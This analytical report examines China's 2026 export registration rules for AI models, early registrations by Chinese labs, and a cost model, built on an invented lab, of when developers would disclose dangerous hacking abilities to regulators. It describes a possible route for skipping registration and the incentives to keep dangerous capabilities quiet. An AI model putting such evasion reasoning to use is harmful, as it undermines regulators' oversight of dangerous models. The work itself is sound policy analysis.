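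The controls do not apply to technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Moonshot therefore doesn't have to register Kimi K3, whose weights have been available since July. A new model isn't public before its first upload, so the exclusion doesn't support the argument that a company can skip registration because uploading the model makes it public. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past open-source releases, which are outside the controls, and future ones, which can get automatic licenses.

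A developer could try to avoid export registration by publishing the weights on a Chinese website, uploading them to a foreign one the next day, and arguing that the technology was already public when it left the country. Officials would probably treat the first upload as the export if people abroad could download the weights from the Chinese site, but the announcement leaves this unclear.

A cautious company would register before publishing any model that might be on the list. A company that didn't would have only a fairly weak legal argument. Developers had some warning that the old rules were changing. Han Kun told AI companies in an April 2026 guide that since 2025 regulators had been looking more closely at transfers of core AI technology, not only at changes of ownership.

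### Notice or permission

For now, the announcement requires the company to give notice by registering before it exports. It doesn't describe a review, a waiting period or grounds for refusal. MOFCOM said the purpose was to learn how much demand there was for such exports, manage them better and guard against risks.

Some English-language coverage made the registration sound like a permit. Stan (2026) reported the registrations under the headline *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) referred to a "new approval". The Chinese report said only that the two companies had completed the registration formalities.

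The final list will bring in real licenses, but their strictness will depend on how a restricted model goes abroad.

| How a restricted AI model reaches users abroad | Planned treatment |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release | Automatic license |
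| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad, or another setting with manageable risk | Can get an automatic license |
| Other local deployment abroad | License application |

MOFCOM says that exports with automatic licenses can go ahead nearly as soon as the company files. The ministry would still learn of each release in advance, but would have little opportunity to stop one. Unexpectedly, an ordinary deployment on a foreign customer's servers needs a fuller application than an open release, which gives the weights to that customer and everyone else. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the proposal as a way to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to its security and its competition with the United States. The leniency toward open releases suggests that officials also wanted to protect the success of Chinese open models.

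The bigger weakness, if officials want to use the notice, is that the announcement sets no minimum interval between registering and exporting. A company could apparently register and publish a model on the same day. That would legally count as prior notice, but the ministry would have no time to test the model or ask the CAC for its opinion. The central bank's 2017 rule for new payment products avoids this problem by requiring a report 30 days ahead.

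The ministry could make registration stricter without changing the announcement much. It could ask a company for more information before completing its file, or use the fourth kind of transaction to demand registration in cases the first three don't cover. The ministry says only that automatic licenses will be "basically" immediate. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei were waiting for clearer operating instructions in October, which suggests that even lawyers who had helped to shape the policy didn't know exactly how it would work.

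### The first registrations

On October 22, six days after the announcement, the account Yuyuantantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The account was responding to speculation that China was about to stop exporting AI technology, and said companies could continue business as before.

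MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reported that the company had completed registration for several models, some recently released and others it expected to release. This is strong evidence, because a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors. The only evidence for DeepSeek's registration is the state-media account. That account is probably right, since DeepSeek could easily have corrected a false report, but it doesn't identify the models.

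MiniMax registered models that it had already released, even though the controls exclude technology that is already public. The company may have released those models only through its own service, or it may have been licensing them to foreign customers in deals still unfinished. It may also have registered everything to be safe.

The unreleased models matter more because, by registering them, MiniMax gave the government prior notice of specific future releases. It is the only Chinese developer that has publicly confirmed doing this. No such notice was confirmed for the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai releases of 2025 and the first eight months of 2026.

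Officials may still have learned very little from MiniMax's notice. If a company registers a model weeks before finishing it, nobody yet knows the final test results. A model can also become better at hacking than its developer planned, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. Unless the company has to update its registration, the ministry's file will describe what the company expected to build.

MiniMax's M4 certainly had abilities worth reporting. It had broken modern cryptographic schemes, and MiniMax restricted the public version. It is not known whether M4 was among the registered models, or whether MiniMax told the ministry about the unrestricted version. That version could matter to officials even if MiniMax never releases it, because someone could steal it. The export form would not cover it, since keeping a model on the company's own machines is not an export.

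### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The new export registration duty was in force when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, the day after state media reported the first registrations, and when it published the model's weights on November 4.

Moonshot's model was almost certainly on the draft list. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters, so it must have at least as many as Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, which is well over the threshold. Moonshot could not rely on the exclusion for public technology because the weights were new. If publishing weights counts as an export, Moonshot had to register before November 4.

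Neither Moonshot nor the ministry is known to have said whether Moonshot filed the registration form. The People's Daily article, published 17 days after the weights came out, praises the release and quotes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, on the growing importance of Chinese open models, but doesn't mention registration. The Communist Party's main newspaper would be unlikely to celebrate a release that the ministry considered illegal, so the article suggests there was no open dispute. It doesn't show that Moonshot filed the form, since the reporter may never have asked.

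Moonshot probably registered. It almost certainly knew about the rule, which had been in the news all week, and two competitors had reportedly completed the process within six days. According to Rong, Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and an unregistered export would be awkward to explain in a prospectus. The prospectus may eventually show whether it registered.

Even a complete registration might not have shown the ministry how well the model could hack, but its test scores were public. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Anyone who read the news at launch, including officials, could therefore learn twelve days before the weights came out that the model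 was far better at hacking than its predecessor, and that Moonshot knew this.

Removing training material has an advantage over screening users' requests, because the person who downloads the weights can't switch it off. But it lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the test by less than ten points, and someone with enough computing power could train the downloaded model on the missing material. The British tests came after the weights were public, too late for the ministry to stop the release because of them.

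It is also unclear whether Z.ai or Alibaba has registered anything. They may not have had to, because they published the weights of GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max before October. They would need to register before publishing the weights of a new model on the list, or before licensing one to a foreign company that wants to run it on its own servers.

In the first seven weeks, one company confirmed that it had registered, state media reported another registration, and the status of one important release is unknown. These cases are not enough to calculate a compliance rate. Yuyuantantian had a reason to publicize companies that registered smoothly, and nobody has published a list of registrations like the CAC's list of chatbots. People's Daily mentions other new models from Tencent and Meituan that month, which a proper count would also have to check. Until MOFCOM publishes its own figures, outsiders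 can't distinguish a company that skips the form from one that files it and says nothing.

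## Why a developer would or would not tell a regulator first

The leading Chinese developers seem to make the filings that the law clearly requires for chatbots, and MiniMax registered its models for export within a week of the new rule. They have more freedom over what else to tell officials, such as the date of a release that needs no filing or that a model is good at hacking. In deciding whether to volunteer such information, a developer can compare what it expects to lose by telling officials with what it expects to lose by keeping quiet.

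### Two expected costs

Officials who hear about a release in advance may delay or block it. The expected cost of telling them is the chance of a delay times its price, plus the chance of a block times the value of the release. Keeping quiet avoids both but risks punishment later, so its expected cost is the chance of punishment times its severity. A developer that cares only about money would tell officials if

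*dD* + *bV* < *pS*

where *d*, *b* and *p* are the chances of a delay, a block and a punishment, *D* and *S* are what the delay and the punishment would cost, and *V* is the value of the release.

Lantern, the invented Hangzhou laboratory, has a model that can take over a water utility's control software. Its founder is deciding whether to tell the CAC about this ability. The numbers below are also invented.

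| Event | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern tells, and officials delay the release by two months | 40% | 100 million yuan | 40 million yuan |
| Lantern tells, and officials block the release | 5% | 600 million yuan | 30 million yuan |
| Lantern keeps quiet, and officials punish it later | 5% | 1 billion yuan | 50 million yuan |

Lantern doesn't tell the CAC first because telling would cost it 70 million yuan, compared with 50 million for staying silent. It would tell if the chance of punishment rose above 7 percent, or if the punishment rose above 1.4 billion yuan. It would also tell if officials took two weeks instead of two months, because the delay would then cost about 25 million yuan and the total cost of telling would fall to 40 million. The CAC could therefore get Lantern to tell it first by promising a quick answer, without adding any new penalty.

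The same founder would probably still file the export form. Suppose filing leads to an automatic licence, with a 2 percent chance of the two-month delay and no chance of a block. The expected cost of filing is then 2 million yuan, while the expected cost of not filing is 5 million even if the chance of punishment is only 0.5 percent. It can therefore be consistent for a developer to file its paperwork carefully while keeping a dangerous ability secret.

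The comparison understates the expected cost of telling regulators, because it assumes that a developer that tells them won't be punished. Ant had its approvals and still lost its listing. If telling only halved Lantern's expected punishment, the total cost of telling would be 95 million yuan. But the comparison also leaves out the personal risk to the people in charge. Manus's founders could not leave China for at least five months, and a founder may fear such a restriction more than shareholders fear a fine.

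### Reasons to tell

Didi had to stop registering new users and later paid a fine of 8 billion yuan after it listed its shares against the CAC's reported wishes. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's July essay, companies obey a new reporting rule because they remember what happened to Didi and Ant. But a founder could also conclude from Didi's case that it is safer not to tell regulators first. Officials had reportedly asked Didi to wait, which they couldn't have done without knowing its plans. A company that tells them about a model risks getting an answer that it must then obey or defy.

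Developers also need things that the state controls, including chips. After Washington approved sales of Nvidia chips, Chinese officials held up purchases to encourage self-sufficiency while AI companies pleaded for more, according to Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot had so little computing power to spare that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3. In the talks on export controls, officials also raised the possibility of restricting funding for AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company that wants to list in Hong Kong also needs the securities regulator to process its filing.

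No developer is publicly known to have lost chips, funding or a listing because it failed to warn officials about a model. The state also needs the laboratories, and an official who cut off Moonshot's chips would damage one of China's best. The legal scholar Angela Zhang points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which leaves it with little commitment to strict regulation.

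Telling a regulator informally takes less effort than submitting a filing, and ChinaTalk describes informal communication between developers and regulators as regular. Officials can use these conversations to ask what a company is about to release, but the company can answer as vaguely as Lantern did on its export form. Lily Ottinger, one of the essay's contributors, notes that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

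Finally, a developer that has warned officials can share the blame with them if someone uses the model to do harm. That prospect gives officials a reason to stall. In ChinaTalk's scenario of a staged release, the state shares responsibility for the model's risks, and officials keep evaluating the model because none of them wants to be blamed for releasing it.

A written warning could even hurt the developer in court. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that, under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. A letter telling the CAC that a model could attack water utilities would help a victim show that the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Silence would protect the developer only if its own test results, which would show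 the same thing, never came out.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Schaefer says the AI market changes substantially every two months, so a two-month delay could make a leading model look ordinary. Developers seem able to accept shorter delays. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Schaefer also thinks customers may soon stop switching models so often, because most need only one that is good enough. In that case, even a six-month wait would matter little to ordinary users.

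A filing can also lead to questions the developer would rather not answer. Registering a chatbot requires a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Schaefer compares model releases with exports of data, which needed the CAC's approval and were badly delayed for two and a half years. Officials were supposed to allow only safe exports, but the rules did not define "safe", so officials stopped approving anything they might later have to justify. No Chinese standard defines an acceptable level of hacking ability for an AI model either.

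In July, Schaefer said she could "almost guarantee" that MOFCOM would be slow to approve models. The ministry has since promised automatic licences for open releases, and the first registrations took less than a week. Her warning now applies better to a developer that volunteers alarming information, because the promise of a quick licence doesn't help an official decide how to respond to it.

Support from local governments is another reason a developer might feel confident releasing a model without telling regulators first. Chinese cities compete to reward AI companies, and Lawfare cites Beijing's vouchers for computing power as an example. A city that has helped to pay for a model has its own reasons to want it released early. But the city can't overrule a national regulator, and a developer that keeps city officials informed has already told part of the state about its plans.

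Earlier releases also make it look safe not to tell regulators first. None of the eleven open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026 led to a known penalty. Chinese laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), even though officials were reportedly discussing restrictions at the time. But these releases are a poor guide to how regulators would treat a more dangerous model. Regulators can also act later. They forgave Yu'e Bao's missing filings in 2013 but later made Ant shrink the money-market fund.

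A developer may not know whom to tell. Even the talks on export controls involved the state planning agency as well as MOFCOM, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. In Manus's case, MOFCOM announced a review, but the planning agency made the decision. Neither the chatbot rules nor the export registration names an office that should receive a warning about hacking. A developer might therefore tell the wrong office, but it has little excuse for telling none, because any laboratory with a registered chatbot already knows people at the CAC's provincial office.

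### What laboratories know about their models

A developer can't report an ability it hasn't found. In 2024, Angela Zhang wrote that some leading Chinese models, about as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT, had not been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities. She also warned that competition was leading companies to give safety a lower priority.

Z.ai's recent models suggest that its testing has improved but still lags behind training. The company published hacking results for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2. The newer model's hacking ability still surprised Z.ai, even though the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

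All of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of the base model that GLM-5.2 used, according to the release notes that Cornelißen published. If a developer honestly describes a model to officials after the main training run, further training could therefore make that description badly wrong a few weeks later.

By August, Z.ai could no longer plausibly deny knowing that its models could hack. Axios reported that the company claimed its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Concordia tests models itself, and in August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

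Developers have a commercial reason to run these tests, because a high score helps sell a model to programmers and security companies. But if they must either report or hide a bad result, they also have a legal reason to avoid testing. A rule that required developers to disclose what they know, without requiring them to test, would therefore reward them for not testing.

### What officials could do with a warning

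If Lantern tells the CAC about the water utility, someone there has to check whether the claim is true, judge how unusual the ability is, and decide what to do before Friday's release.

China has some of the institutions for this. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But no Chinese government assessment of a major model's hacking ability is publicly known.

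The benchmark that the industry ministry began building in July 2026 may not fill the gap. An institute under the ministry admitted that existing frameworks were inadequate and invited companies to help design a new one, Chen reported. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will try to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, which is useful, but hacking and biological weapons are not among the six headings. The plan lists 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the existing chatbot tests. Official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies also mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

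MOFCOM has even less basis for judging a model. Schaefer says the ministry knows nothing about safe AI and would have to rely on someone else's test. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, officials will misjudge some models, and an open model they wrongly clear will spread around the world.

The security services may be much better than the regulators at judging what a new model can do. In ChinaTalk's most secretive scenario, which is fictional, the Ministry of State Security and the army's cyber force test each new model before anyone else gets it. State hackers could presumably tell within days whether a model was useful for hacking. It isn't publicly known whether the CAC or MOFCOM has ever asked them to test one.

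Officials who can't assess a warning may ignore it, which leaves the developer with some protection and almost no downside. They may instead hold the model until someone senior takes responsibility, and the developer then suffers badly for its honesty. The calm around Kimi K3 suggests that officials would ignore a warning, but the data-export delays suggest that they would hold the model, so a developer can't easily estimate how long a delay would last.

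### Long laxity and sudden crackdown

Angela Zhang's broader theory of how Chinese regulators behave is relevant to the chance of punishment in the comparison. She thinks they leave a new industry alone for years, crack down on it suddenly, and then relax again. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* describes how she applies this pattern to AI. Large internet companies went through it earlier, growing with little oversight until 2020, when China moved within months from a "lax and tolerant approach" to an aggressive one, according to the HKU Bulletin (2022). The crackdown cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value.

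Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains the pattern with a model she calls the dynamic pyramid, whose three parts are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Power is concentrated at the top, and information moves up slowly. Regulators therefore "tend to wait until the problem has grown to be rather serious", as she put it in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. When the leadership acts, enforcement is abrupt and erratic. This destroys investors' confidence, and the state then uses the weak market to justify further intervention, according to Yeo's review of *High Wire* in the journal Pacific Affairs. Zhang's 2024 paper finds similarly late and damaging responses in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy crisis and the property market.

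If she is right, a developer can't estimate its risk from last year's penalties. The chance of punishment would stay near zero for years and then jump for every developer at once, perhaps because of something a competitor did. Officials might also punish old conduct, as they did when they fined internet companies for mergers up to nine years old. Suppose there is a 12.5 percent chance that a crackdown on AI begins in the next two years, and a 60 percent chance that officials would then punish Lantern. These invented figures give a 7.5 percent chance of punishment, just enough to make telling regulators first the better choice in the example above.

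The theory also suggests that warning a regulator privately might not help a developer much. If information moves slowly up the hierarchy, the developer could warn a provincial official and still surprise the leaders who decide whom to punish.

Yukyung Yeo, of Kyung Hee University in Seoul, accepts much of the account of the internet companies but considers it an open question whether AI will follow the same path. Zhang thinks the CAC is short of staff and resources compared with older ministries. Yeo finds this hard to reconcile with the CAC's political power and close ties to the Communist Party. Zhang also expected that China would be less strict with AI if the United States was cautious about regulating it, so that Chinese companies would not lose ground. Yeo doubts this because Xi treats cybersecurity as part of national security.

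Events in 2026 only partly fit Zhang's argument. The United States became less permissive in June, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, according to RANE. China was drafting its own export controls at about the same time. This fits her view that Chinese regulators take account of American policy, though here it pushed them toward control instead of leniency. The Chinese controls fit her picture of late and sudden action less well, because MOFCOM consulted companies for months and acted before any known disaster with a Chinese model. But the ministry also promised automatic licences for open releases, so the lax phase may not be over. Zhang's theory doesn't predict when the next crackdown will come, so it is hard to test and of limited use to a founder choosing a launch date.

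### ChinaTalk's forecasts

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers estimated what would happen when a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. They considered three outcomes. In the first, the developer releases the model openly with minimal intervention. In the second, ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and the public gets a limited version much later. In the third, the state keeps the real model secret.

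| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider argues that open models benefit many parts of the Chinese state a little, but harm security agencies that don't want to share hacking tools. Zakaria raised his estimate of the likelihood of an open release after Kimi K3 came out without fuss. Ottinger thinks permanent secrecy is unlikely because the Party wants Chinese developers to have the best tools available. Irene Zhang points to China's long history of secret strategic projects, such as its nuclear weapons program, and thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory.

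None of the four estimated how likely a developer is to release a model without telling regulators first. "Minimal intervention" describes what officials do, and officials may do little about a release even when they have known about it for weeks.

The forecasts suggest a rough upper limit on the chance of a release without notice. Ministries can't get first access to a model or keep it secret unless they know about it, so a developer could surprise them only in the first outcome, which the writers give an average chance of 32.5 percent. If we assume, for illustration, that developers would tell officials beforehand in half of those cases, the chance falls to about 16 percent. Zakaria gives the first outcome 45 percent, but his chance of a release without notice should be well below that because he expects a developer to seek informal approval for such a model. The limit is rough because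 a surprise release followed by a harsh crackdown doesn't fit any of the three outcomes.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since provided a partial test. Its release in November, with no publicly known intervention, looks most like the first outcome.

### Start-ups, platforms and state-backed laboratories

A start-up has the most to gain from a fast release. Webster notes that open models bring start-ups the attention they need to attract investors and staff, and that start-ups lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company realized that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money from it. A long delay could make such a company miss its next funding round, and it has few other businesses for officials to punish. Its interests change when it prepares to sell shares to the public.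 MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, told investors about its export registration, and Moonshot will soon have to write a prospectus.

For a platform such as Alibaba, one model is a small part of the business. If officials could do 50 billion yuan of damage to its shops, cloud services and payments, even a 0.5 percent chance of that would mean an expected loss of 250 million yuan, more than three times what telling the regulator first costs in Lantern's case. Alibaba can also tolerate a delay because it has its own data centers and can sell access to a model without publishing the weights. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's technical staff and managers disagreed in January 2026 over whether to publish the weights.

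A large platform would also find it harder to keep a release secret. Government-backed funds have bought "golden shares" in important subsidiaries of the technology giants, which give officials more control over business decisions, Angela Zhang told The Strategist. An official with that kind of access might learn of a release from inside the company before it decided whether to tell the CAC.

A state-backed laboratory can hardly hide a major model from the agency that funds it, and it loses less from a delay because its funding doesn't depend on sales. It is therefore the least likely of the three to release a model without any official knowing. But the funding agency may want a success to report and may be slow to pass on bad news. The CAC or MOFCOM could then learn that the model was dangerous months after the funding agency did.
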